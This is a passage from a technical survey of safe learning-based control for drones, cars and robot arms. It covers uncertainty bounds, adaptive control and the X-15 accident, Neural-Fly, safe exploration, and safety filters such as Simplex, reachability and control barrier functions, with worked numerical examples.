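If every command has size 0.1 and the wind never moves the drone more than 0.05 metres a step, the estimate can be wrong by as much as 0.5, however long the flight lasts. If the gusts are also independent and equally likely anywhere in that range, the typical error after 100 steps is only about 0.03. Most of that accuracy depends on the gusts being independent, an assumption that feedback easily breaks. A drone holding still against a steady breeze commands a constant correction and doesn't move, so the regression estimates that its motors have no effect.

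A Gaussian process makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the correction. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, narrow near the data and wide away from it. A kernel, chosen by the engineer, sets how closely the outputs at two nearby inputs should agree. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every input $z$ and after every round of learning,

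$$|\mu_n(z) - f(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z), \qquad \beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{d}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, $d$ is the number of state variables, and $\gamma$ is the most information that the data collected so far could have revealed. $B$ is an upper limit on the roughness of the true function, as measured by the kernel. With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 5$, one variable and 99% confidence, $\beta_n$ is about 5.6, so the bound is much wider than the two standard deviations that engineers often use. The bound also requires independent Gaussian noise and a known $B$, though the value of $B$ is usually a judgement. Schoellig and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the height of bumpy ground and found that badly chosen kernel settings led to wrong predictions with high confidence where there was no data.

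Neural networks can represent more complicated corrections, but their bounds are weaker. The usual approach relies on a Lipschitz constant, the most that an output can change per unit change in input. Engineers can limit the network's constant $L_{net}$ during training by rescaling its weights, a technique called spectral normalisation. If the true correction has constant $L_f$, the error at a new point is at most

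$$\text{error at the nearest training point} + (L_f + L_{net}) \times \text{distance to it}.$$

If both constants equal 1, an error of 0.02 at a training point gives an error bound of 0.22 at a point only 0.1 away. $L_f$ is a property of the real machine, so the designer has to assume its value. Conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from held-out data, replaces this assumption with one about how closely new data resemble the old.

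### Planning inside a tube

Model predictive control can use any of these bounds. Let $z_k$ be the planned position and $e_k = x_k - z_k$ the gap between the drone and its plan. The toy drone adds a correction of $-0.5\,e_k$ to each planned command, so the gap halves at every step and then picks up a new disturbance $d_k$ of at most $\delta$:

$$e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + d_k, \qquad |e_k| \le \delta\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 2\delta.$$

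A drone that starts on its plan therefore stays inside a tube of radius $2\delta$ around that plan. If the drone must stay within 1 metre of its line and $\delta = 0.1$ metres, the planner keeps the plan within 0.8 metres of the line and leaves 0.2 metres for error. This is called constraint tightening. Without the correction, the disturbances would add up, and a ten-step plan would need the whole metre as margin.

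As before, the disturbance combines wind and model error. Suppose the wind contributes at most 0.05 metres, commands never exceed 0.5, and the estimate of $b$ is off by at most 0.1. The model error then contributes up to $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ metres, for a total of 0.1. Learning $b$ exactly would halve $\delta$ and leave 0.9 metres to plan in. Further learning would not reduce $\delta$, because the remaining 0.05 metres comes from the wind.

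A gust that pushes the drone 0.3 metres breaks the guarantee. If the plan runs along the 0.8-metre line and the drone is already at the edge of its tube, the gap between the drone and the plan becomes $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.4$, which puts the drone 1.2 metres out. The loop is still input-to-state stable, so the drone comes back, but it has already exceeded the limit.

When the bound is a probability, the designer chooses how much margin to leave. Schoellig and colleagues simulated a car crossing the bumpy ground with a speed limit of 0.6. Their planner required the predicted speed plus $\beta$ standard deviations to stay below the limit. With $\beta = 0$, the car broke the limit. Raising $\beta$ to 2 reduced the violations but increased the trip's cost function value, and collecting data on the stretch the car had not sampled lowered that value again. The stated confidence is approximate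 in methods like this because a Gaussian process predicts one step at a time, and planners use approximations, such as linearising the model, to propagate its uncertainty over later steps.

### The X-15

Adaptive control, which adjusts the controller while the system runs, grew out of autopilot design in the 1950s, when engineers wanted one controller for an aircraft that behaved very differently at different speeds and altitudes. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early method, the MIT rule, that nudged each parameter in the direction that reduced the tracking error. The method could become unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement.

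The best-known failure involved a different scheme, the MH-96 controller on one of the three X-15 rocket planes. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the controller kept its gains, the strength of its corrections, as high as possible. It raised them unless it detected oscillation at around 0.5 hertz, in which case it lowered them. Pilots generally rated this plane at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

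On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls at 85,000 feet. The plane drifted 15 degrees off its heading near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, then entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the MH-96 began to oscillate and kept the plane from pulling out of its dive. The plane broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

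Dydek and colleagues reproduced most of this sequence in simulation by removing 80% of the effectiveness of one control surface. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that accounted for the limits on how far the surfaces could move, and the simulated plane completed its manoeuvre. Their conclusion that a modern design would have flown every X-15 mission safely goes too far, because the simulation assumes that a loss of control effectiveness caused the accident, and the new controller is designed to handle exactly that fault. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also blame electrical and instrument failures and a cockpit design that affected the pilot's decisions, and better adaptation would not have corrected a misleading instrument.

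### A stability proof and its assumptions

The remedy for rules of thumb like these was to derive the update from a Lyapunov function. Suppose a badly hung load pushes the drone further off its line the further off it already is, with unknown strength $a$. In continuous time, with a dot for rate of change,

$$\dot{x} = a\,x + u, \qquad u = -(\hat{a} + 1)\,x,$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the current estimate of $a$. If the estimate were right, the loop would be $\dot{x} = -x$ and the error would fade. To cover wrong estimates, the designer counts the estimation error as part of the energy:

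$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}(a - \hat{a})^2, \qquad \dot{V} = -x^2 + (a - \hat{a})\left(x^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\dot{\hat{a}}\right).$$

The error $a - \hat{a}$ is unknown, but the update $\dot{\hat{a}} = \gamma x^2$ makes the bracket multiplying it zero. That leaves $\dot{V} = -x^2$, so the drone returns to its line whatever the value of $a$. The estimate only has to become large enough to stabilise the drone. Then $x$ goes to zero and learning stops, even if $\hat{a}$ is still wrong.

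The proof also assumes there is no wind. In wind, $x$ never settles at zero, so $x^2$ stays positive and $\hat{a}$ rises forever. This would be harmless if the motors responded instantly, because a higher gain would only pull the drone back harder. But real motors take time to respond, and with that delay, a strong enough correction makes the drone overshoot further each time.

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues published examples in which adaptive controllers became unstable despite their stability proofs. In the best known, the designer's model is a first-order system that no amount of feedback can destabilise. The true system has fast dynamics that the designer left out, and it becomes unstable once the feedback gain passes about 17. A small persistent disturbance pushed the adapted gain past that point. The stability proof did not cover this case because it assumes a complete model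 and no disturbances.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the repairs that followed, several of which change the update rule. A dead zone would stop the drone's updates whenever the error is small enough to be caused by wind alone. Leakage pulls the estimate gently back towards its starting value, much as regularisation restrains the weights of a neural network. Projection keeps the estimate within a fixed range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded for a stated class of neglected dynamics, and demonstrates this on the Rohrs example. Another approach keeps the original rule but requires commands varied enough to identify all the parameters.

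Each of these methods has a drawback. A dead zone allows a small permanent error, leakage erases what the system has learned, and projection requires knowing the safe range beforehand. Annaswamy and Fradkov's survey shows how much of the field's later work went into managing such trade-offs.

### Neural-Fly

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined a neural network with adaptive control by letting only a small part of the model change in flight. They split the aerodynamic force on a quadrotor into two factors,

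$$f(q, \dot{q}, w) \approx \phi(q, \dot{q})\,a(w).$$

The features $\phi$ depend on the drone's motion and are the same in every wind, while the coefficients $a$ depend on the wind $w$. A network learned the features beforehand from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds up to 6.1 metres per second.

This separation can fail because a drone leans into the wind, so a network could infer the wind speed from the lean. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the wind from the features, and penalised features that made the wind easy to predict.

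In flight, a Raspberry Pi on board adjusted only the coefficients:

$$\dot{\hat{a}} = -\lambda\hat{a} - P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi\hat{a} - y) + P\phi^\top s.$$

The first term is leakage. The second corrects the coefficients when the predicted force differs from the measured force $y$, and the third corrects them when the drone is off its path, as measured by $s$. The matrices $P$ and $R$ set how strongly the update reacts. O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone in a 2.5-metre-wide figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives its mean distance from the path in centimetres, with wind speeds in metres a second.

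| Controller | No wind | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12.1 | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear controller, no adaptation beyond an integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI, which estimates the leftover force directly | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's update without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
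| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Learned features cut the error in varying wind from 12.1 to 6.9 centimetres, and features from a smaller drone of a different shape worked almost as well (last two rows). Most of the winds in the last three columns were stronger than any in the training data. The mean error was 7.5 centimetres outdoors, with satellite positioning and a breeze of up to 17 kilometres an hour.

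The accompanying theorem states that the tracking error converges exponentially to a region whose size is at most

$$\sup_t \big[\,C_1\|d\| + C_2\|\epsilon\| + C_3\,(\lambda\|a\| + \|\dot{a}\|)\,\big],$$

where $d$ is the part of the force that the features miss, $\epsilon$ is measurement noise and $\dot{a}$ is how fast the wind's coefficients change. The term $\lambda\|a\|$ is the price of leakage. The result does not need deliberately varied commands, which is a real advance on older adaptive laws. But nothing in it bounds $d$ in a 12-metre wind when the training stopped at 6, so it explains how the error depends on each cause without giving a figure in centimetres. It also leaves out the limits of the motors, and O'Connell and colleagues call for more research on flying near them.

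### Adapting to damage

Unlike wind, a failed motor changes how strongly a drone responds to its controller's commands. Suppose the toy drone loses 80% of its thrust, so that $b = 0.2$, and learns the new value perfectly. Relearning can keep this drone safe, but it can't restore its speed. Only the wind's 0.05 metres remains in $\delta$. With the old feedback, the drone's distance from the plan shrinks by just a tenth each step, and the tube grows to a radius of 0.5 metres. Making the feedback five times stronger reduces the radius to 0.1 metres. In both cases, holding the drone in its tube can take half of the available command. The other half can move the plan forward by at most 5 centimetres a step, compared with 40 before the failure.

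*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) relearns a robot's dynamics on the same principle as Neural-Fly, adjusting only 100 numbers, about 1% of a network trained in simulation. When a payload made a real quadrotor 35% heavier, adaptation cut the reported tracking errors by 15% to 26%, except for heading error, which the payload barely affected.

The policy in *MAVEN* (2026) adjusts its commands using a second network's summary of recent flight, so it needs no separate model update. A single policy flew the same seven-waypoint track three times in a row, with researchers attaching magnets to the hovering drone between flights. In another test, it coped with a severe loss of thrust. Because the policy is trained with reinforcement learning, the training does not guarantee stability.

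Walking robots have adapted to even larger changes. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes one model that controlled robots with locked knees, added weight and legs on stilts. In one test it needed 7 to 8 seconds to find a workable gait. After researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, which had never happened in training, it learned to walk on its knees within tens of seconds.

A system can react faster when engineers know which fault to expect, because it only has to detect a failure they have already described instead of learning new dynamics. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) combines a fault detector with a predictive controller that models the motors. Once a rotor fails, the drone spins and vibrates, so the system has to plan its route and control its flight under those conditions. The drone flew through cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forests with a failed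 rotor.

Before any damage, the method in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) records how well each gait in a library holds up over continued walking. After damage, it uses those records to choose gaits for short trials. It doesn't return the robot to a starting position between trials, because a robot damaged in the field has nobody to pick it up. In 108 simulated tasks, the method improved final walking quality for robots with amputated legs, broken lower legs and locked joints.

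### Learning without crashing

All of these systems need informative data, but collecting it can be dangerous, as the regression example shows. Doubling the size of the commands halves the error in $\hat{b}$, but larger commands push the drone closer to its limits. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum identified this conflict in 1960 and, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, argued that a good controller must probe to learn and be cautious to remain stable. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, point out that the problem is circular, because learning the dynamics takes data, collecting data must be safe, and what is safe depends on the dynamics.

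One method starts with at least one control setting already known to be safe. It then tests the setting with the most uncertain outcome, choosing only from those whose estimated chance of staying safe, minus a margin for uncertainty, is high enough. Each trial reduces the margin for similar settings, which allows new ones to be tested. Each trial must also end in a state from which the system can start again, so the method suits a drone in a test hall better than one over a hillside with a failing motor.

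Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy instead, perhaps one trained in simulation. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy explore as long as

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic cost of this action, then the cautious policy} < \text{budget}.$$

If the drone has used 4 of its budget of 10, the new policy may act when the pessimistic estimate is 5, but the cautious policy takes over when the estimate is 7. Predictive safety filters similarly always keep a way back to safety. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode respects the budget. They also tested SOOPER on hardware.

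However, the budget limits the *expected* cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred flights complies. The theorem also assumes that the cautious policy is at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, including those that only an exploring drone would reach. This is a demanding assumption for a policy trained in a simulator.

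Vignola and colleagues draw many plausible models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and require the policy to be safe in all of them. They explore only when the policy that looks best would not yield enough information about the dynamics. Their proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the true dynamics, and the number of samples this requires grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With illustrative values in their formula, 99% confidence takes about 680 samples for one state variable and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for the twelve that describe a quadrotor. They found that far fewer were enough in practice. They also acknowledge that the problem is ill-posed without prior knowledge, since no policy can be certified safe if the dynamics could be anything.

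All three proofs assume that the unknown dynamics stay the same, which is a further problem for resilience. A motor failure changes the dynamics, so it can make the proofs' bounds false, along with any other bound learned from healthy motors.

### When the change outpaces the learner

Bernstein (2024), in *Research Directions for Resilient Control of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that prior training cannot prepare a controller for changes that nobody could anticipate. Bernstein calls instead for "fast, targeted learning" of the few details that matter most to the closed loop. The required speed depends on whether the change is gradual or sudden.

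When the dynamics change gradually, the learner's estimate lags behind by a constant amount. If the learner removes half of its error each step while the true effect drifts by 0.05 metres per step, its error settles at 0.1 metres. Adding this to the earlier $\delta$ of 0.1 metres doubles the tube's radius to 0.4 metres and leaves 0.6 metres to plan in. The engineer can account for the drift in advance if its rate has a known limit. The $\dot{a}$ term in Neural-Fly's theorem accounts for drift in the same way.

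A sudden change is harder to handle because the error may grow before the learner has any useful data. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports a flight test in which engineers weakened a remotely piloted aircraft's natural stability in roll. They wanted deviations to double every half second but only made the aircraft neutrally stable, so it no longer righted itself. The errors were large at first but shrank as the system learned the new dynamics. If deviations had doubled every half second, a learner that needed two seconds would have faced a deviation sixteen times its original size. A drone with deviations growing at that rate would have to be within about 6 centimetres of its intended path when the fault occurred to stay within 1 metre of it.

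Some systems can fail before they adapt and then try again. *LocoFormer* carries what it has learned from one attempt to the next, because a very unstable robot may fall before it can adapt. A delivery drone gets only one attempt, so something other than the learner has to keep it in the air for the first second or two. The fixed policy $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$ would keep the toy drone stable after an 80% loss of thrust, since it is stable for any $b$ between 0 and 4. It would correct the drone's errors slowly, but it would work without detecting the change.

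## How can a safeguard overrule an unsafe learned controller?

A simple fixed policy can keep a damaged drone in the air while a learner adapts, and a safety filter can decide when that policy takes over. The learned policy proposes each action, and the filter changes it only if the action would leave no safe way to continue. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes three parts: a monitor that checks the proposal, a rule for intervening, and a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own.

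Like the drone flying at a cliff, a car can be lost before it breaks any constraint. A car at speed $v$ that can brake at $a$ stops in $v^2/2a$ metres, so a car at 20 metres a second with brakes of 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres. If a lorry has broken down 30 metres ahead and the car cannot swerve, no policy can prevent the crash. With $d$ for the distance to the lorry, the spare distance is

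$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Under full braking, $h$ stays constant because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. The states with $h \ge 0$ therefore form an invariant set, and the filter must keep the car in this set whatever the learned driver proposes.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The oldest design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It runs a complex controller alongside a simple one that engineers have verified, and switches to the simple controller before the state leaves the region where that controller is known to work. In the car, the learned controller drives until $h$ is nearly zero, and then the simple controller applies the brakes fully.

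*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one branch of runtime assurance, a general name for systems that check an unverified controller during operation and override it if necessary. The unverified controller can also be a person, as in the US Air Force system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive. The main advantage of runtime assurance is that the safety proof covers only the switch and the backup, so it gets no harder as the learned controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller itself.

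Designers also have to decide when to hand control back to the learned driver. An unlatched system does this as soon as the state is safe again, so the car may alternate rapidly between accelerating and braking if the learned driver keeps accelerating towards the lorry. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until a release condition is met, such as the car having stopped.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

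A car's safe region fits in one line of algebra, but few machines are that simple. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe region numerically, by treating control as a game against the disturbance. Let $g(x)$ be a margin that is negative in forbidden states, such as the distance to the lorry. Starting from $V_H = g$, the computer works backwards in time:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

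It repeats this until the values stop changing. The result $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller always takes the best available action under the worst possible disturbance. For the car, this is the gap left after an emergency stop. At a distance of 60 metres and a speed of 20 metres a second, $V$ is 20 metres. If the brakes might deliver anything between 2 and 5 metres per second squared, the worst case is 2, and $V$ falls to −40 metres.

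The filter accepts a proposed action if $V$ would stay at or above zero under every allowed disturbance, and otherwise applies the action that maximises $V$ in the worst case. No filter with the same guarantee can intervene less. Computing $V$ on a grid becomes impractical as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the car's two variables, a trillion for six, and $10^{24}$ for the twelve that describe a quadrotor. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but the guarantee then depends on verifying the network.

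When a system has a finite number of states, researchers call a similar safeguard a shield. It often enforces a rule written as a temporal logic formula. Suppose a drone uses one unit of charge per leg of its route and must never run out in the air. The computer deletes every state in which one unit is left and the base is two or more legs away, because the next leg would empty the battery in the air. It then deletes states from which every action leads to a deleted state, and repeats this step until only states with enough charge to reach the base remain. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that this approach needs some prior model of the system.

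### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. The designer supplies a function $h$ that is positive inside a chosen safe region, and the filter limits how fast it can fall. In discrete time, the one-step condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Each step can use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining margin, so $h$ never becomes negative. The continuous-time version is $\dot{h} \ge -\kappa h$, and the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposal:

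$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\kappa\, h(x).$$

For many machines $\dot{h}$ is linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

For the car, $\dot{d} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = u$, so the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\kappa = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car may hold its speed at 60 metres from the lorry but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, and at 40 metres at the full 5. The intervention grows gradually, whereas Simplex would do nothing until the last moment. People seem to prefer gradual intervention. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) found that in assisted motor racing, a filter drawing on barrier functions intervened more smoothly than a least-restrictive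 one and better preserved the driver's sense of control.

Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part. A designer might use the two-second rule that many drivers learn, $h = d - 2v$. At the boundary $h = 0$, the condition requires braking at $v/2$. At 10 metres a second this is 5, the most the car can manage, but at 20 it is 10, and the optimisation has no solution. At 30 metres a second a gap of 60 metres satisfies the rule, although stopping takes 90. There is no general method for avoiding such mistakes. Hsu and colleagues report that the known construction methods work for restricted classes of system and scale poorly. The reachability value $V$ is a valid barrier function when it is smooth, but computing it again requires a grid.

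### Predictive filters with a backup plan

Predictive filters check one trajectory at a time instead of describing the whole safe region. In model predictive shielding, the computer simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the backup brings the system to a region known to be safe, the filter accepts the proposal. If not, it applies the backup, which it already checked at the previous step. These successive checks guarantee safety, provided the first one succeeds. That safe region can be very small. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a vehicle at rest, an aircraft circling in clear air and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

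Suppose the car updates its controls once a second and is 75 metres from the lorry. The driver proposes to hold 20 metres a second. After one second, that would leave 55 metres, and stopping takes 40, so the filter accepts. A second later, the same proposal would leave only 35 metres, too few to stop, so the filter brakes fully and the car stops 15 metres short of the lorry.

This leaves some of the road unused. A more elaborate filter optimises the whole trajectory to find a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal. In this example, it would brake at only 1.14 metres per second squared for the next second, leaving just enough room for a full stop. To allow for wind and model error, it can keep a safety margin, called a tube, around the planned trajectory. If the optimiser finds no plan, the system follows the rest of the last safe plan it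 found.

| Filter | Computed beforehand | Computed at each step | Main obstacle to scaling | Source of extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The value of every state on a grid | A look-up and a comparison | Grid size, beyond about six variables | Only the assumed disturbances |
| Barrier function | The function $h$ | A small optimisation | Finding a valid $h$ | A small safe region or a low $\kappa$ |
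| Predictive shielding | A backup policy and a final safe region | One simulation | Long simulations | A weak backup |
| Predictive filter with a tube | Tube, tightened limits and final safe region | A trajectory optimisation | Computing time | A wide tube or a short horizon |

Designers can also combine these approaches in a backup barrier function, which simulates a backup policy and then applies barrier conditions along the simulated path. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two predictive ones by the set of states in which each leaves the learned controller's proposed action unchanged, a sensible measure of caution.

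### When the model is wrong about the brakes

On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. A filter that still uses the dry-road value approves every gap above 40 metres, including those between 40 and 100 metres, where the car can no longer stop in time. If it intervenes at 40 metres, the car hits the lorry at 15.5 metres per second. Switching to a different kind of filter would not help, because the reachability grid, the barrier function and the simulated backup all use the same wrong braking value.

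A filter that always assumes the road is icy keeps the car safe on both surfaces but makes it slow on a dry road. With 40 metres of clear view, the car could travel at only 12.6 metres a second instead of 20. The car can safely go faster if the filter learns the grip from data, provided it uses the lowest value that the data have not ruled out. Even then, the car may be unable to stop in time if the grip changes suddenly. If it reaches an icy patch 60 metres from the lorry, $h$ drops instantly from 20 to −40, and even a perfect update to the grip estimate comes too late.

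Late measurements cause a similar error. At 20 metres a second, a position that is half a second old is wrong by 10 metres, a quarter of the stopping distance on a dry road. *Physical AI* lists fresh state estimates among a filter's requirements, along with feasible corrections and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### What filtering costs a learned policy

Many researchers have assumed that a filter makes a learned policy perform worse, because it blocks exploration and overrides actions. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. They train the policy in a world where every action passes through the filter, and keep the same filter in deployment. If the trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered world, then the policy and filter together satisfy

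$$V^{\text{filtered}}(s) \ge V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

from every state $s$ in the largest safe set, where $V$ is now expected reward and $V^{*}_{\text{safe}}$ is the best that any policy with zero probability of failure can achieve.

The filter allows only safe behaviour and leaves every safe policy unchanged. The behaviours possible with the filter are therefore exactly the safe ones possible without it, so the best reward with the filter equals the best reward a safe policy can achieve without it.

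The theorem requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues say such a filter is infeasible to compute for most robots of practical interest. Training must also start inside the set, and the dynamics and rewards must never change, so the theorem no longer applies once a motor wears. Disturbances generally have to be bounded too. If the wind follows a bell curve, an arbitrarily large gust is always possible, and there may be no state from which the probability of failure is exactly zero. With a more restrictive filter, such as one that assumes ice on a dry road, the policy can be no better than the best one the filter allows.

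Oh and colleagues tested imperfect filters on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks and five training runs for each. One filter simulated a learned backup policy and checked that the robot came to a stop. With this filter, the robot committed no safety violations during training, and its final reward equaled or exceeded the reward without a filter. The other filter used a learned value function instead of a simulation and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods.

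### Learning the backup and the safe region

Much of a filter's restrictiveness comes from a weak backup policy, and learning can improve the backup without weakening the safety proof. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start with a small region around an equilibrium where they can prove that a simple linear controller works. They then train a backup policy to reach that region. The policy scores $\beta^N$ if it arrives safely in $N$ steps, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and zero if it fails, so faster recoveries score higher. The learned backup doesn't have to be verified in advance, because the filter simulates it from the current state at every step. If the backup performs badly, the filter becomes more restrictive but stays safe. They then train the task policy with the filter built in as its last layer.

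Their hardest test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. Over ten training runs with 1,000 test flights each, it never went above the ceiling. The table gives the typical position error of three methods that were safe on every flight. Some error is unavoidable because the top of the loop is off limits.

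| Method | Position error in metres |
|---|---|
| Predictive shielding | 1.99 |
| Backup barrier filter with a hand-designed backup | 1.34 |
| Backup barrier filter with a learned backup | 0.59 |

The learned backup could recover from 69% of the relevant states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one. When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, the drone was still always safe, but its tracking was 41% to 45% worse. This fits the advice of Oh and colleagues to train with the filter in place. Adding two walls nearly tripled the number of conditions to check but made each decision only about a third slower, and decisions still took under a millisecond on a data-centre graphics processor.

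All of this requires a known model without random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. Leaving out uncertain dynamics is a serious gap for a system that must survive damage.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) builds a learned safe region into a predictive controller. A neural network predicts the highest joint speed from which a robot arm can still stop in time, given the arm's posture and direction of movement. Small errors in the network are enough to break invariance, which means the arm can be in a state that the network labels safe when every possible next state is labelled unsafe.

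Lunardi and colleagues therefore let the arm's plan leave the learned region as long as it returns within a set number of steps. One version of their controller keeps the planned return time fixed while searching for a later one. If it finds none in time, the arm follows a separate plan to a safe stop. They prove that the arm never breaks a constraint if it can stop from every state in the learned region and the computer finds the stopping plan in time.

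Lunardi and colleagues ran 400 simulations per controller on an arm reaching for a target near obstacles. A controller without a safe region failed almost 70% of the time with a short planning horizon. With a longer horizon and the predicted speed limit cut by more than 30%, the version required to plan a return to the safe region failed less than 2% of the time, and its cost function was about 18% above the optimum. A controller that always planned to come to rest never failed, but its cost function was more than 30% above the optimum. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their theorems' assumptions hold in practice, as the remaining failures illustrate.

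### Does a filter make a system resilient?

Most of the proofs above assume the system starts inside the safe region, but a gust or an icy patch can push it out even if the controller takes no unsafe action.

Some filters do pull the system back toward the safe set. Suppose a gust leaves the toy drone 4 metres from its line, and the barrier function for its 2-metre strip is $h = 2 - |x|$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the one-step condition requires the drone's distance outside the strip to at least halve each second. The drone could return to 3 metres, then 2.5, then 2.25, and satisfy the condition forever without re-entering the strip, so it would miss a goal of returning within 3 seconds. Defining the barrier function for a 1.5-metre strip instead fixes this in still air, because the drone is then at most 1.81 metres from its line after 3 seconds.

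Sometimes the fallback cannot return the system to a safe state and can only limit the damage. The car that meets ice 60 metres from the lorry cannot avoid hitting it, but full braking cuts the impact speed from 20 to 12.6 metres a second, which removes 60% of the car's kinetic energy. A filter that returns an error when its optimisation has no solution would lose this benefit.

A safeguard can also fail by keeping the system safe but stopping it from completing its task. If a tall building stands between a drone and the clinic and the learned policy keeps steering straight ahead, the filter will hold the drone in front of the building until the battery runs low. Roboticists call a related problem the freezing robot. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype driverless cars that took the exit ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderate traffic. Kushwaha and Biron list both deadlock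 and optimisations without a solution as open problems for barrier filters.

One response is to require progress as well as safety. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds stability guarantees to a predictive filter, ranging from staying near a target to converging on it, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance task. The designer must then supply a target or reference path, so the filter depends on the mission. Training with the filter in place may also help, because a policy that hovers in front of a wall earns little reward.

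Reach-avoid methods are closer to what a resilience goal needs. They use two margins: $g(x)$, which is negative in states the system must never enter, and $\ell(x)$, which is positive in the region it should return to. The recursion becomes

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max\big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}(f(x,u,w))\big\}\Big\}.$$

A value of zero or more means that the system can reach the target region by the deadline without entering a forbidden state on the way.

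A drone might be required never to stray more than 5 metres and to return to within 2 metres in 3 seconds. If its motors can move it 1.5 metres a second and gusts push it by at most 0.5, it regains at least 1 metre a second and can recover in time from anywhere in the 5-metre zone. If wear halves its thrust, it regains only 0.25 metres a second. It can then recover in time only from within 2.75 metres, and it needs 8 seconds to recover from a gust that pushes it 4 metres out. An operator could calculate this before take-off and keep the worn drone away from shared airspace.

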